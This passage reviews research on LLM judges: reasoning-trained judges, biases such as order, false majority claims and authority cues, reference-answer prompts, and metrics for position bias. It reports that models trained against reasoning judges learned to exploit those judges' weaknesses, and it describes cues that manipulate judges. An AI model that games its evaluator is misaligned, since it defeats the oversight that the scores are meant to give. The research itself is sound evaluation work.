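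Training helped much more with checkable answers than with human preferences. With each pair shown in a single order, the 70B model's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% on PPE Correctness, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on PPE Preference, where the gold labels are votes from Chatbot Arena. Its RewardBench score rose from 85.4% to 93.3%, though this result is slightly inflated because the researchers used that benchmark to choose which version of the model to keep.

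General reasoning training produced some of the same gains. DeepSeek's distilled 70B model, a Llama fine-tuned on chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reached 71.1% on PPE Correctness. But it judged only 46.0% of JudgeBench pairs correctly in both orders, slightly below the ordinary Llama's 48.6% and well below J1's 60.0%. The full DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, reached 68.9% on the same measure.

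The researchers also sampled 32 chains of thought for each pair and took the majority verdict, which is close to the averaging over explanations that Wang, Zhang and Choi left untested. This required 32 times as much generated text but raised accuracy over the whole of PPE only slightly, from 59.8% to 61.3% for the 8B judge and from 69.6% to 70.4% for the 70B.

A pointwise version of J1 scored each response separately, so the order of the responses couldn't affect its verdict. The 8B version scored the right response higher on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and tied on 9.4%. The best pairwise version chose the right response in both orders on 43.9% of pairs and changed its verdict when the order changed on 28.7%. If ties and changed verdicts both count as half right, the pointwise judge scores 58.5% and the pairwise judge 58.3%. The pointwise judge was more consistent, but about equally good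 at recognising the better response.

Other projects have trained judges to reason. DeepSeek-GRM, JudgeLRM and RM-R1 use reinforcement learning, while EvalPlanner learns from pairs of better and worse chains of thought. EvalPlanner used the same 22,000 response pairs as J1. Its 70B version did about as well as J1 on RewardBench but worse on JudgeBench, where it scored 56.6%.

Training can also narrow the gap between judges that reason and judges that don't. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models of several sizes score single responses from 0 to 9, and measured how well the scores agreed with those of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, on 738 examples. Before fine-tuning, the models generally agreed with it more when they reasoned. The exception was the 1.7B model, which often skipped the reasoning even in reasoning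 mode. After fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b's scores, both kinds of judge improved and the difference became much smaller. When the researchers used the reasoning judges to train other models, those models learned to exploit the judges' weaknesses.

### Biases that survive the reasoning

Reasoning doesn't remove the biases of ordinary judges, but the evidence that it makes those biases worse is weak. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family, and the distilled 70B model with Llama 3.3. They also tested GPT-4o. From results on four sets of preference pairs, they concluded that reasoning models favour the response that appears last.

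Their accuracy figures can be converted to the signed bias score used earlier. If each pair has one correct response, then

b = accuracy with the correct response first − accuracy with it second.

DeepSeek-R1 favoured the second response, with b ranging from −0.03 to −0.25. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model, had a stronger bias on all four sets, with b ranging from −0.20 to −0.54, so the preference looks like a trait of DeepSeek's models that reasoning reduced. The distilled model leaned towards the second response on three sets and may have learned this from R1's chains of thought.

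Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that the models treat the first response as a step in an argument and the second as its conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the responses. The DeepSeek models then favoured the second response more strongly, an effect the researchers call superficial reflection bias. DeepSeek-V3 showed it too, so it isn't specific to reasoning models.

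The researchers also told the judges that most people preferred the wrong response. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one set fell from 73% to 37%, and its chains of thought often began with an independent assessment, followed by reasons to side with the majority. The researchers concluded that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to such claims, but on average over the four sets, each reasoning model lost less accuracy than its non-reasoning counterpart. R1 lost 20.5 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 32.5, while the distilled model lost 28 and Llama 3.3 lost 36.5. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, lost only 7.

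The clearest case of a reasoning model doing worse than a non-reasoning model comes from multiple-choice questions where the researchers attributed a wrong answer to an authority. The distilled model lost 32 points on history questions and 26 on psychology questions, while Llama 3.3 lost 17 and 6. These results need some caution because the distilled model's accuracy on the mathematics questions, before any change to the prompt, varied from 37% to 57% between experiments. The full DeepSeek-R1 lost no more than DeepSeek-V3 in any of the four subjects.

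Warnings helped with some biases but not others, much as in Yin and colleagues' tests. A system prompt with an instruction to ignore popular opinion raised R1's accuracy under a false majority claim from 50% to 68%. The prompt also included an instruction to give all positions equal attention, but accuracy changed by at most two points, whichever position held the correct response.

### Results for the models of late 2026

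In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested newer judges with data from CALM, a benchmark of judging biases. Like Bellibatlu and colleagues, they also repeated the original prompt to account for random variation. The table gives the excess, which is the share of verdicts that a cue changed minus the share that repetition changed, in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers broke the reasoning in the better response, so the judge should have changed its verdict. That column gives the share of verdicts that wrongly stayed the same, corrected for chance.

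| Judge | Hidden reasoning | Order swap | Claimed majority | Emotional tone | False citation on better response | Missed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | off | 21 | 3 | 30 | 14 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | 3 | 1 | 38 | 29 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | 1 | 5 | 31 | 35 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | off | 3 | 6 | 29 | 31 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 6 | 6 | 35 | 29 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | off | 6 | 3 | 35 | 26 | 2 |

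Order had little effect on any of the 2026 judges, with or without hidden reasoning. All of them wrote a short explanation before the verdict, so the test compares judges that only explained with judges that also reasoned beforehand. There was no sign that low-effort reasoning protects a judge against the other cues. The two judges that used it missed the most flaws, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to the reasoning. The large effects of tone and citations are also hard to interpret, because an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear and a judge may be right to penalize an invented citation.

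The low position bias may not carry over to other tasks. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on choosing the better of two summaries. Swapping the order reversed 24% of the choices made by gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, and 53% of those made by DeepSeek-V3.1. These raw flip rates include random changes.

Direct verdicts are returning in decision models, which write no text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight, including two built on Qwen3.8-27B. Those two were as accurate as Qwen3.8-27B, but they had more excess for both order and a claimed majority. For order, their excess was 8 and 14 points, against 6 for Qwen. For a claimed majority, it was 26 and 27 points, also against 6. The lack of an explanation could be responsible, but so could the extra training or the different form of the request. The typical 2026 language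 model cost 37 times as much per judgment as the typical decision model, mostly because of the text it wrote.

The amount of reasoning can also vary widely between models with thinking turned on. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models on moral questions with thinking on and off. Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens per call, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. A developer who compares reasoning judges should therefore record how many reasoning tokens each one used, as well as whether thinking was on.

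## Judging with a reference answer

The developer gets a reference answer from a model or a person who sees only the question, so neither candidate influences it. The developer then adds the reference to the judge's prompt under its own label, and the judge compares both candidates with it before giving a verdict.

Zheng and colleagues' reference prompt for mathematics and reasoning questions puts the reference answer between the question and the two candidate answers. The prompt is otherwise close to their solve-first prompt, but the judge starts by comparing the candidates with the reference instead of solving the problem.

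### Why a separate answer helps

In one MT-Bench example, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the user asks whether it is true, false or uncertain that bananas cost more than both. The statement is true, but both candidates answered "false". With the default prompt, GPT-4 called both answers accurate and chose the one it described as clearer. When given the question alone, it answered correctly.

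A judge that solves the problem first can copy a mistake from the candidate answers. A reference answer avoids this because the model writes it without seeing the candidates, but it may still be wrong if the model can't solve the problem.

In the fruit example, a correct reference would show that both candidates are wrong, but not which is better. A reference helps a pairwise judge most when exactly one candidate matches it. Otherwise, the judge needs another criterion or the option to declare a tie.

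References can also save computation. Comparing every pair of six models in both orders takes 30 judgments per question, and a judge that solves the question first writes a new solution each time. A single reference can be reused for all 30 judgments. But if the reference is wrong, it affects all of them, whereas some of the 30 separate solutions might have been right.

### Eleven judges with and without references

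*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest comparison of reference prompts for pairwise judges. It tests 11 open-weight judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2024, on 1,385 pairs with human labels. The pairs come from five datasets: the natural part of LLMBar, its adversarial part, MT-Bench without ties, InstruSum (summaries written to specific instructions) and HREF (tasks such as extraction and rewriting). Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average over the two.

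GPT-4o wrote the references, except in the row labelled "own reference". The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 11 judges. The last column weights the five datasets equally.

| Prompt | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 83.1 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| Explain-first | 82.0 | 60.1 | 75.4 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 71.2 |
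| Own reference, inserted | 84.6 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 69.5 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o reference, inserted | 85.5 | 66.3 | 74.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| HREF prompt, no reference | 84.1 | 54.0 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
| HREF prompt, with reference | 85.3 | 62.3 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Detailed criteria, no reference | 83.4 | 67.8 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| RefMatch | 84.6 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
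| RefEval | 86.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 79.1 |

The researchers wrote the RefEval and RefMatch prompts themselves. With RefEval, the judge picks the candidate that follows the instruction better, and the prompt explains how to use the reference in deciding. With RefMatch, the judge picks the candidate that is more similar to the reference. In both, the judge gives its verdict without writing any reasoning.

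Simply inserting a GPT-4o reference raised accuracy by 1.7 points over the direct verdict, while RefEval raised it by 6.8. Some of RefEval's gain comes from its detailed criteria, which added 1.4 points without any reference. The fairest estimate of what the reference and its instructions add is therefore 5.4 points, the difference between the criteria alone (73.7) and RefEval (79.1).

On MT-Bench, however, the detailed criteria lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 70.9%, possibly because they include a rule to prefer brief answers without explanations. That rule suits LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the wrong response is often the more elaborate one, but MT-Bench's questions often need a full answer. With RefEval, which keeps the same rule, accuracy on MT-Bench rose to 76.7%. The reference may have helped the judge tell how much detail each question required.

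### What the instructions add

The prompt behind the 74.0% result places the reference after both candidates and describes it as the output of a strong AI assistant, but the prompt's rules don't mention the reference. RefEval describes the reference as "effective and factually correct", and three of its six rules explain how to use it. Under those rules, the judge should check the candidates' facts against the reference, work out why the reference is a good response and how closely each candidate matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it.

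Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to these explicit instructions. But the HREF prompt also includes instructions to compare the responses with the reference, one each for instruction-following, natural language and factual accuracy. Adding the reference and those instructions to the HREF prompt raised accuracy by only 2.3 points. Another variant, with the reference labelled "ground truth" and one general rule on using it, reached 75.2%.

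The position of the reference in the prompt may also matter. RefEval and RefMatch place it before the candidates. The four other prompts with a single GPT-4o reference place it after them and scored between 74.0% and 76.2%, below RefMatch's 77.7%. The judges process text from left to right, so they can take the reference into account while reading the candidates only if the reference comes first. This explanation is untested because the prompts also differ in their wording, but a developer could easily check it by changing only the reference's position.

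A version of RefMatch that required a short explanation before the verdict did no better, scoring 76.2%, although it also moved the reference to the end.

### Why weaker judges gained most

The next table compares the direct prompt, the detailed criteria and RefEval for each judge.

| Judge | Direct | Detailed criteria | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.4 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
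| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 82.3 | 80.1 | 84.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 71.8 | 77.3 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 71.8 | 79.4 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 65.6 | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 61.2 | 69.6 |

Mistral-7B gained 22.6 points between the first column and the last, and Llama-3-8B gained 17.4. Most of those gains came from the criteria rather than the reference. Between the last two columns, the five judges that scored below 75% without a reference gained an average of 6.7 points, and the other six gained an average of 2.1. Qwen2.5-14B did slightly worse with the reference, although the paper describes an improvement for every judge.

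(These figures don't quite match the overall averages. The last two columns average 75.8 and 80.0, not 73.7 and 79.1, which would make the gain from the reference about 4 points.)

Weaker judges probably gain more because the reference supplies information they lack. Llama-3.1-70B may already have most of the information in a GPT-4o reference. Gemma-2-9B with a reference matched the score of Llama-3.1-70B without one.

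GPT-4o itself gained little from references it had written. Its accuracy was 86.8% with the detailed criteria and 87.6% with RefEval. RefMatch lowered it to 84.6%, so telling a capable judge to look for similarity to a reference can be worse than giving it none.

References also raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because all 11 judges read the same reference and an error in it could also make them agree.

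### Who should write the reference

With the prompt that only inserts the reference, replacing the judge's own answer with GPT-4o's raised average accuracy by only 0.7 points. The two largest judges were slightly more accurate with their own references (82.9% against 82.6%), while the judges with at most 9 billion parameters were more accurate with GPT-4o's (69.4% against 68.5%). References from a stronger model might have a larger advantage with RefEval, which makes more use of the reference, but the main comparison doesn't include self-written references with that prompt.

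Shi and colleagues tried RefEval with references from weaker models. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with one from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, 85.0% with one from Mistral Nemo and 85.6% with one from GPT-4o. The choice of reference model made less difference for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy was 71.0% without a reference and between 72.6% and 73.5% with references from the same three models. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any sensible answer as an example, even one the judge could have written.

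Running RefEval separately with references from different frontier models and taking a majority vote raised average accuracy slightly, from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Most developers would probably not consider the 0.1-point gain from three to five references worth two more judgments per pair.

Shi and colleagues tested whether people can write references that help strong judges. From LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs, they randomly selected 23 that GPT-4o had misjudged while using its own references. One of the researchers then corrected those references, seeing the instruction but not the candidates or the human label.

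| Judge | Detailed criteria, no reference | RefEval, GPT-4o references | RefEval, 23 references edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0 | 79.9 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.3 | 82.8 | 84.6 |

The edits raised accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points, or about five or six more correct pairs out of 319. Editing 23 references could have added at most 7.2 points, so for most of the edited pairs a better reference didn't fix the verdict.

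GPT-4o's gain is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose pairs it had judged wrongly, so any change in its verdicts was likely to be an improvement. The other three judges gained about as much, although the pairs weren't chosen for those judges' errors. The result is good evidence that some machine-written references contain mistakes that mislead even strong judges. It doesn't show how much a developer would gain by having people edit a random sample of references, most of which may need no correction.

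### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A judge that writes its own reference is limited by how well it can answer the question. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this limit in pointwise judging. Eleven judges first answered questions, then marked answers from three weaker models as correct or incorrect, with and without their own answers as references. The largest question set was 1,400 items from MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

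Without references, the judges were too lenient. On MMLU Pro, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 points above the share that really were. Being able to answer a question was also only weakly related to judging other models' answers to it. The researchers measured this with a partial correlation, which here removes the effect of whether the judged answer was correct:

r(G, J | A) = (r_GJ − r_GA · r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)).

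G is 1 if the judge answered the question correctly, J is 1 if its mark was right, and A is 1 if the judged answer was correct. Each r on the right-hand side is an ordinary correlation between two of these. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU Pro, the partial correlation rose from 0.28 with chain of thought to 0.57 with a self-written reference. The average rise was about 0.35 across all 33 combinations of judge and question set in the paper's tables.

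A higher correlation doesn't mean the judges became more accurate, because the correlation rises whenever a judge relies on its own answer, even if that answer is often wrong. Suppose a judge follows its reference strictly and the candidate's answer is right. The judge marks that answer correct if the reference is also right and incorrect if the reference is wrong, so J always equals G.

References should improve a judge's accuracy only if they are right often enough. On MMLU Pro, self-written references worked better than chain of thought for judges that could answer more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets. They infer from the correlations and the threshold that a wrong reference can make a judge reject a right answer.

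They left pairwise judging untested, but a wrong reference should do less damage there. Suppose that one candidate is right and the other wrong, and that the judge prefers whichever matches its reference. Let g be the probability that the reference is right, m the probability that a wrong reference makes the same mistake as the wrong candidate, and u the judge's accuracy when the reference matches neither. Then

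accuracy = g + (1 − g)(1 − m)u.

With invented values of g = 0.7, m = 0.3 and u = 0.6, the judge is right on about 83% of pairs. A pointwise judge that followed the same references would accept only 70% of the right answers. The pairwise judge does better because a reference that matches neither candidate counts against both.

The value of m depends on where the reference comes from. If one model wrote both the reference and the wrong candidate, the two probably share a mistake, and m could be close to 1. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 wrote the references, judged the answers and was also one of the models being compared. A developer can avoid the problem by getting references from a model that isn't in the comparison.

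### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a reference it should follow. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. They gave 13 judges questions from four datasets, each with a reference and a single answer, and asked them to decide whether the answer agreed with the reference.

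One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the replacement is Bing Russell, an actor's name drawn at random from the dataset. The researchers also prepared two answers, one naming each. The judge should accept only the answer that matches the reference it is given, even when that reference is Bing Russell.

In these random swaps, the new reference is another answer of the same type, such as a person or a number. In plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote a wrong but believable alternative, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what makes up Iceland.

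Most judges did well with the original references and much worse with the replacements. The largest losses were on SciQ, a set of science questions. GPT-4o's accuracy there fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random replacements and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible ones. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. The table gives results for random replacements on SciQ. A perfect judge would score 100 in the third column and 0 in the fourth.

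| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accepts answer that matches new reference | Accepts answer that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 32.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 47.1% | 76.9% |

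The judges failed in different ways. GPT-4o usually rejected both answers, one for being false and the other for not matching the reference. Qwen2.5-72B mostly accepted the true answer even though the reference contradicted it.

The problem nearly disappeared when the new reference matched the answer the judge would have given, which rules out a general inability to follow the task. Larger models weren't consistently better. Thinking reduced Qwen3-30B's loss on SciQ from 49.3 points to 13.8, but the 4-billion-parameter version's loss fell only from 44.3 to 40.0.

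Prompting was less effective. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1 with random swaps and from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. Chain of thought increased the loss from random swaps to 66.2 points but reduced the loss from plausible swaps to 17.8. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which chain of thought had turned a right mark into a wrong one after a random swap. In all of them, GPT-4o used its own knowledge to override the reference. On the question about Mowgli's enemy, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

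Whether that counts as a failure is debatable. A person who saw Bing Russell listed as Mowgli's enemy would suspect an error in the test, and a judge that overrides bad references could be useful. The behaviour is harmful when the reference is right and the model's knowledge is out of date, or when the right answer depends on a local rule or company policy. The first case is somewhat less worrying because on FreshQA, which labels questions by how often their answers change, the judges followed the new reference more reliably for fast-changing facts than for permanent ones.

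Suppose one candidate matches the reference and the other matches what the judge learned in training. If a judge's choices followed the acceptance rates in the table, GPT-5 would nearly always pick the candidate that matches the reference, GPT-4o would be close to chance, and Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B would favour the other candidate. This is a guess, because a pairwise judge sees both answers at once, which may make the match with the reference more obvious, and Lee and colleagues didn't test that.

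### When many answers are acceptable

A reference can mislead even if it is correct and the judge follows it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in news summaries and in short answers to factual questions. People had labelled each summary sentence as faithful to the article or not. Half of the short answers were correct and half were hallucinated. The judge saw a reference, the source material, both, or neither.

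Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy,

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of faulty items flagged + share of sound items left alone),

which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses. The middle column of the table gives the share of sound summary sentences that the judge wrongly flagged.

| Evidence | Summaries, balanced accuracy | Sound sentences flagged | Questions, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
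| None | 0.565 | 80% | 0.645 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 85% | 0.919 |
| Source | 0.769 | 31% | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 70% | 0.903 |

On the factual questions, the judge was more accurate with the reference answer than with the source passage. Some of this gain is almost automatic, because each question had one correct answer and the judge mainly had to check whether a response matched the reference. The judge also caught more hallucinated answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

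The score of 0.645 without evidence is a low baseline, however. When Kumar and colleagues also removed the question and left only the answer, balanced accuracy rose to 0.79. They suggest that the question had prompted the judge to think of its own answer and reject anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this isn't certain, but if they're right, a judge given no reference can still in effect use its own answer as one.

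On the summaries, giving the judge only the reference didn't help, and adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Each reference was a good summary written by a person, but good summaries of the same article can include different facts. The judge tended to flag a true sentence as unsupported if the reference omitted that fact. When it had both texts, its behavior was closer to what it did with the reference alone than with the article alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article. These results come from a single judge, and the researchers describe the test on questions as exploratory, though repeat runs gave nearly the same figures.

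Like the previous two studies, this one had the judge assess one response at a time. In a pairwise comparison, false alarms partly cancel out because both summaries are likely to contain facts that the reference omits. The judge still favors the summary that happens to select the same facts as the reference, or that adds less to it. RefEval's rule against content beyond the reference would strengthen that preference.

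Shi and colleagues' results for InstruSum suggest that a reference does less damage when judges compare pairs. RefEval raised the 11 judges' average accuracy on summaries from 71.0% to 74.5%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 81.0% without a reference to 80.7% with one. But the two studies differ in more than format. InstruSum's instructions narrow the range of acceptable summaries, and its labels record which summary people preferred overall, not which sentences were false.

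RevisEval, a 2025 method, handles questions with several acceptable answers by adapting the reference to the responses being compared. This could stop a judge from penalising a response for a reasonable choice of content. But whoever writes the adapted reference has seen the responses, so mistakes in the responses can influence the reference, much as they influence a solve-first judge.

Shi and colleagues also used references in training, and the effect varied with the type of task. DeepSeek-V3 wrote one reference for each of 60,000 instructions, for about $40 in total. The researchers first trained two small models, based on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, directly on these references. Each model then wrote five responses to every instruction and judged all ten pairs with RefEval. Finally, the researchers trained each model to prefer its best response to its worst.

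When judging with references, Llama scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, up from 67.5 without them, and Qwen scored 70.0, up from 65.1. Other LLM judges assigned these scores, so the scores may reflect those judges' preferences as well as better answers. Both models gained substantially on coding and mathematics. Llama also gained considerably on creative tasks, but Qwen gained less.

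## Position bias: how large it is and when it appears

A pairwise prompt has to put one answer first. With some judges in 2023, the order affected the verdict more than which model had written the answers. The effect is much smaller in the best judges of 2026, but its size still depends heavily on the judge, the task and the pairs being compared.

### The first measurements

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, reused the 80 questions and the judge prompt from the original Vicuna evaluation. The prompt asked for a score from 1 to 10 for each answer and then an explanation, and it told the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment. The researchers compared Vicuna-13B's answers with those of two other models, presenting each pair in both orders.

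| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Results that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions when Vicuna's answers came second, but on only 2 when they came first. GPT-4 as the judge favoured the first answer instead. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca, Vicuna won equally often in both orders, but four verdicts still changed when the order was swapped.

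Asking for the explanation before the scores slightly raised agreement with the majority of three human annotators, from 52.7% to 56.5% for GPT-4 (a gain of about three questions) and from 44.4% to 52.6% for ChatGPT. The annotators averaged 71.7% agreement with that majority, though each annotator's own judgment counted toward it.

On the pairs of very similar GPT-3.5 answers that Zheng and colleagues used, even GPT-4 was consistent only 65.0% of the time. Each judge's inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured the first answer. GPT-4 favoured the first answer in 24 of these pairs and the second in 4. GPT-3.5 favoured the first in 40 and the second in 1, and Claude-v1 favoured the first in all 60, although part of Claude's preference was for the name "Assistant A".

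GPT-3.5 leaned towards the first answer in Zheng and colleagues' tests but strongly favoured the second in the earlier study, where it was the model behind the ChatGPT judge. Asking for scores doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-3.5 still leaned towards the first answer when they had it score both. The two studies also differed in their answer pairs and the rest of their prompts. Adding three sample judgments to the MT-Bench prompt was enough to reverse the bias, with GPT-3.5 then favouring the second answer on 28.7% of pairs and the first on 16.2%.

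The sample judgments made all three judges more consistent. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, and Claude-v1's rose from 23.8% to 63.7%. But GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as before, and the longer prompts made each call four times as expensive.

### Close pairs and open questions

Position bias is much stronger when the two answers are similar in quality. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, it gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped on 67.5% of questions. This rose to 73.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Vicuna-13B, and to 98.8% (79 of 80 questions) with the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

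The type of question also made a large difference in the MT-Bench tests:

| Category | Consistent | Favoured first | Favoured second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Coding | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Extraction | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Roleplay | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Science and technology | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Writing | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Humanities | 36% | 60% | 4% |

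This may be the same effect. If two answers to a mathematics problem give different results and one is right, they differ greatly in quality, while two competent essays on economic policy may differ only in emphasis.

The split between position (b) and content (q) introduced for direct verdicts makes this more precise. A pair flips when |b| > |q|, so for a judge with a constant pull towards one slot,

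flip rate = P(|q| < |b|).

How often a judge flips depends on the test pairs as much as on the judge. Suppose b is 0.95 and q follows a bell curve centred on zero across pairs. When the answers are nearly alike, so that q has a standard deviation of 0.5, the judge flips on 94% of pairs. With a standard deviation of 5, it flips on 15%.

A flip rate on near-identical answers therefore measures how the judge chooses when there is little difference between them. A high rate may do little harm to a single choice, since neither answer is much worse. When the answers clearly differ in quality, the flip rate measures how often position outweighs that difference. GPT-4's consistency figures of 65.0% and 98.8% are both correct, but neither describes its consistency in general.

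Wang, Li and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4's scores. Verdicts often changed when the two answers' scores were at most one point apart and were fairly stable when the gap was three points or more. This is partly because a small shift in either score can reverse a one-point lead.

### Fifteen judges and three measures

The largest study devoted to position bias is *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* by Lin Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025). (Soumik's later paper has the same main title.) The study collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges, some of them comparing three answers at once. The pairwise tests compared 30 models with Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench, and 10 models with human work on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Judges could call a tie only on DevBench.

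The study uses three measures. Repetition stability shows whether a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same prompt again. For each query, the researchers take the share of runs that produced the most common verdict, then average over queries:

RS = (1/N) Σⱼ maxₖ (runs of query j with verdict k) / (runs of query j).

Position consistency (PC) is one minus the flip rate. Preference fairness (PF) gives the direction of the flips. Its published formula multiplies counts by proportions and then rescales the result, but for pairs it simplifies to

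PF = (r − p)/n,

where r is the number of pairs that flip towards the second answer, p the number that flip towards the first, and n the number of pairs. Without ties, this is the signed bias score b with its sign reversed, so PF is −0.2 on the ten invented pairs used earlier.

The table gives results for six of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench RS | MT-Bench PC | MT-Bench PF | DevBench PC | DevBench PF |
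|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The researchers conclude from the high stability scores (RS) that position bias is not random variation. That is mostly right, but chance could still explain about a third of GPT-4's flips on MT-Bench, where its RS is 0.97. With three runs per prompt, a judge that has two options and gives its less common verdict with probability m has an expected RS of 1 − m(1 − m), while two independent runs disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). Randomness alone should therefore produce a flip rate of about 2(1 − RS). For GPT-4 that is 6%, compared with an observed flip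 rate of 18%. For GPT-4o it is close to zero, so nearly all of its 24% flip rate comes from order.

The direction of position bias varied between tasks, even for a single judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no overall lean on MT-Bench, but on DevBench, nearly all the verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped favoured the answer shown second. GPT-4 had no clear lean on MT-Bench and favoured the first answer on DevBench. So a developer can't measure the direction on one task and use it to correct for bias on another.

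Lin Shi and colleagues also report that position consistency rises strongly with the gap in quality between the answers, while length has little effect. Their evidence on quality is weaker than it looks because their measure of the gap depends on consistency. They measure the gap as the distance between a model's win rate and one half, and count every flipped pair as half a win. Flips therefore push the win rate towards one half, and consistency must be at least twice the measured gap. For example, a model with a 90% win rate must have a consistency of at least 0.8. The MT-Bench comparison with LLaMA-13B is better evidence because people already knew that LLaMA-13B was much weaker.

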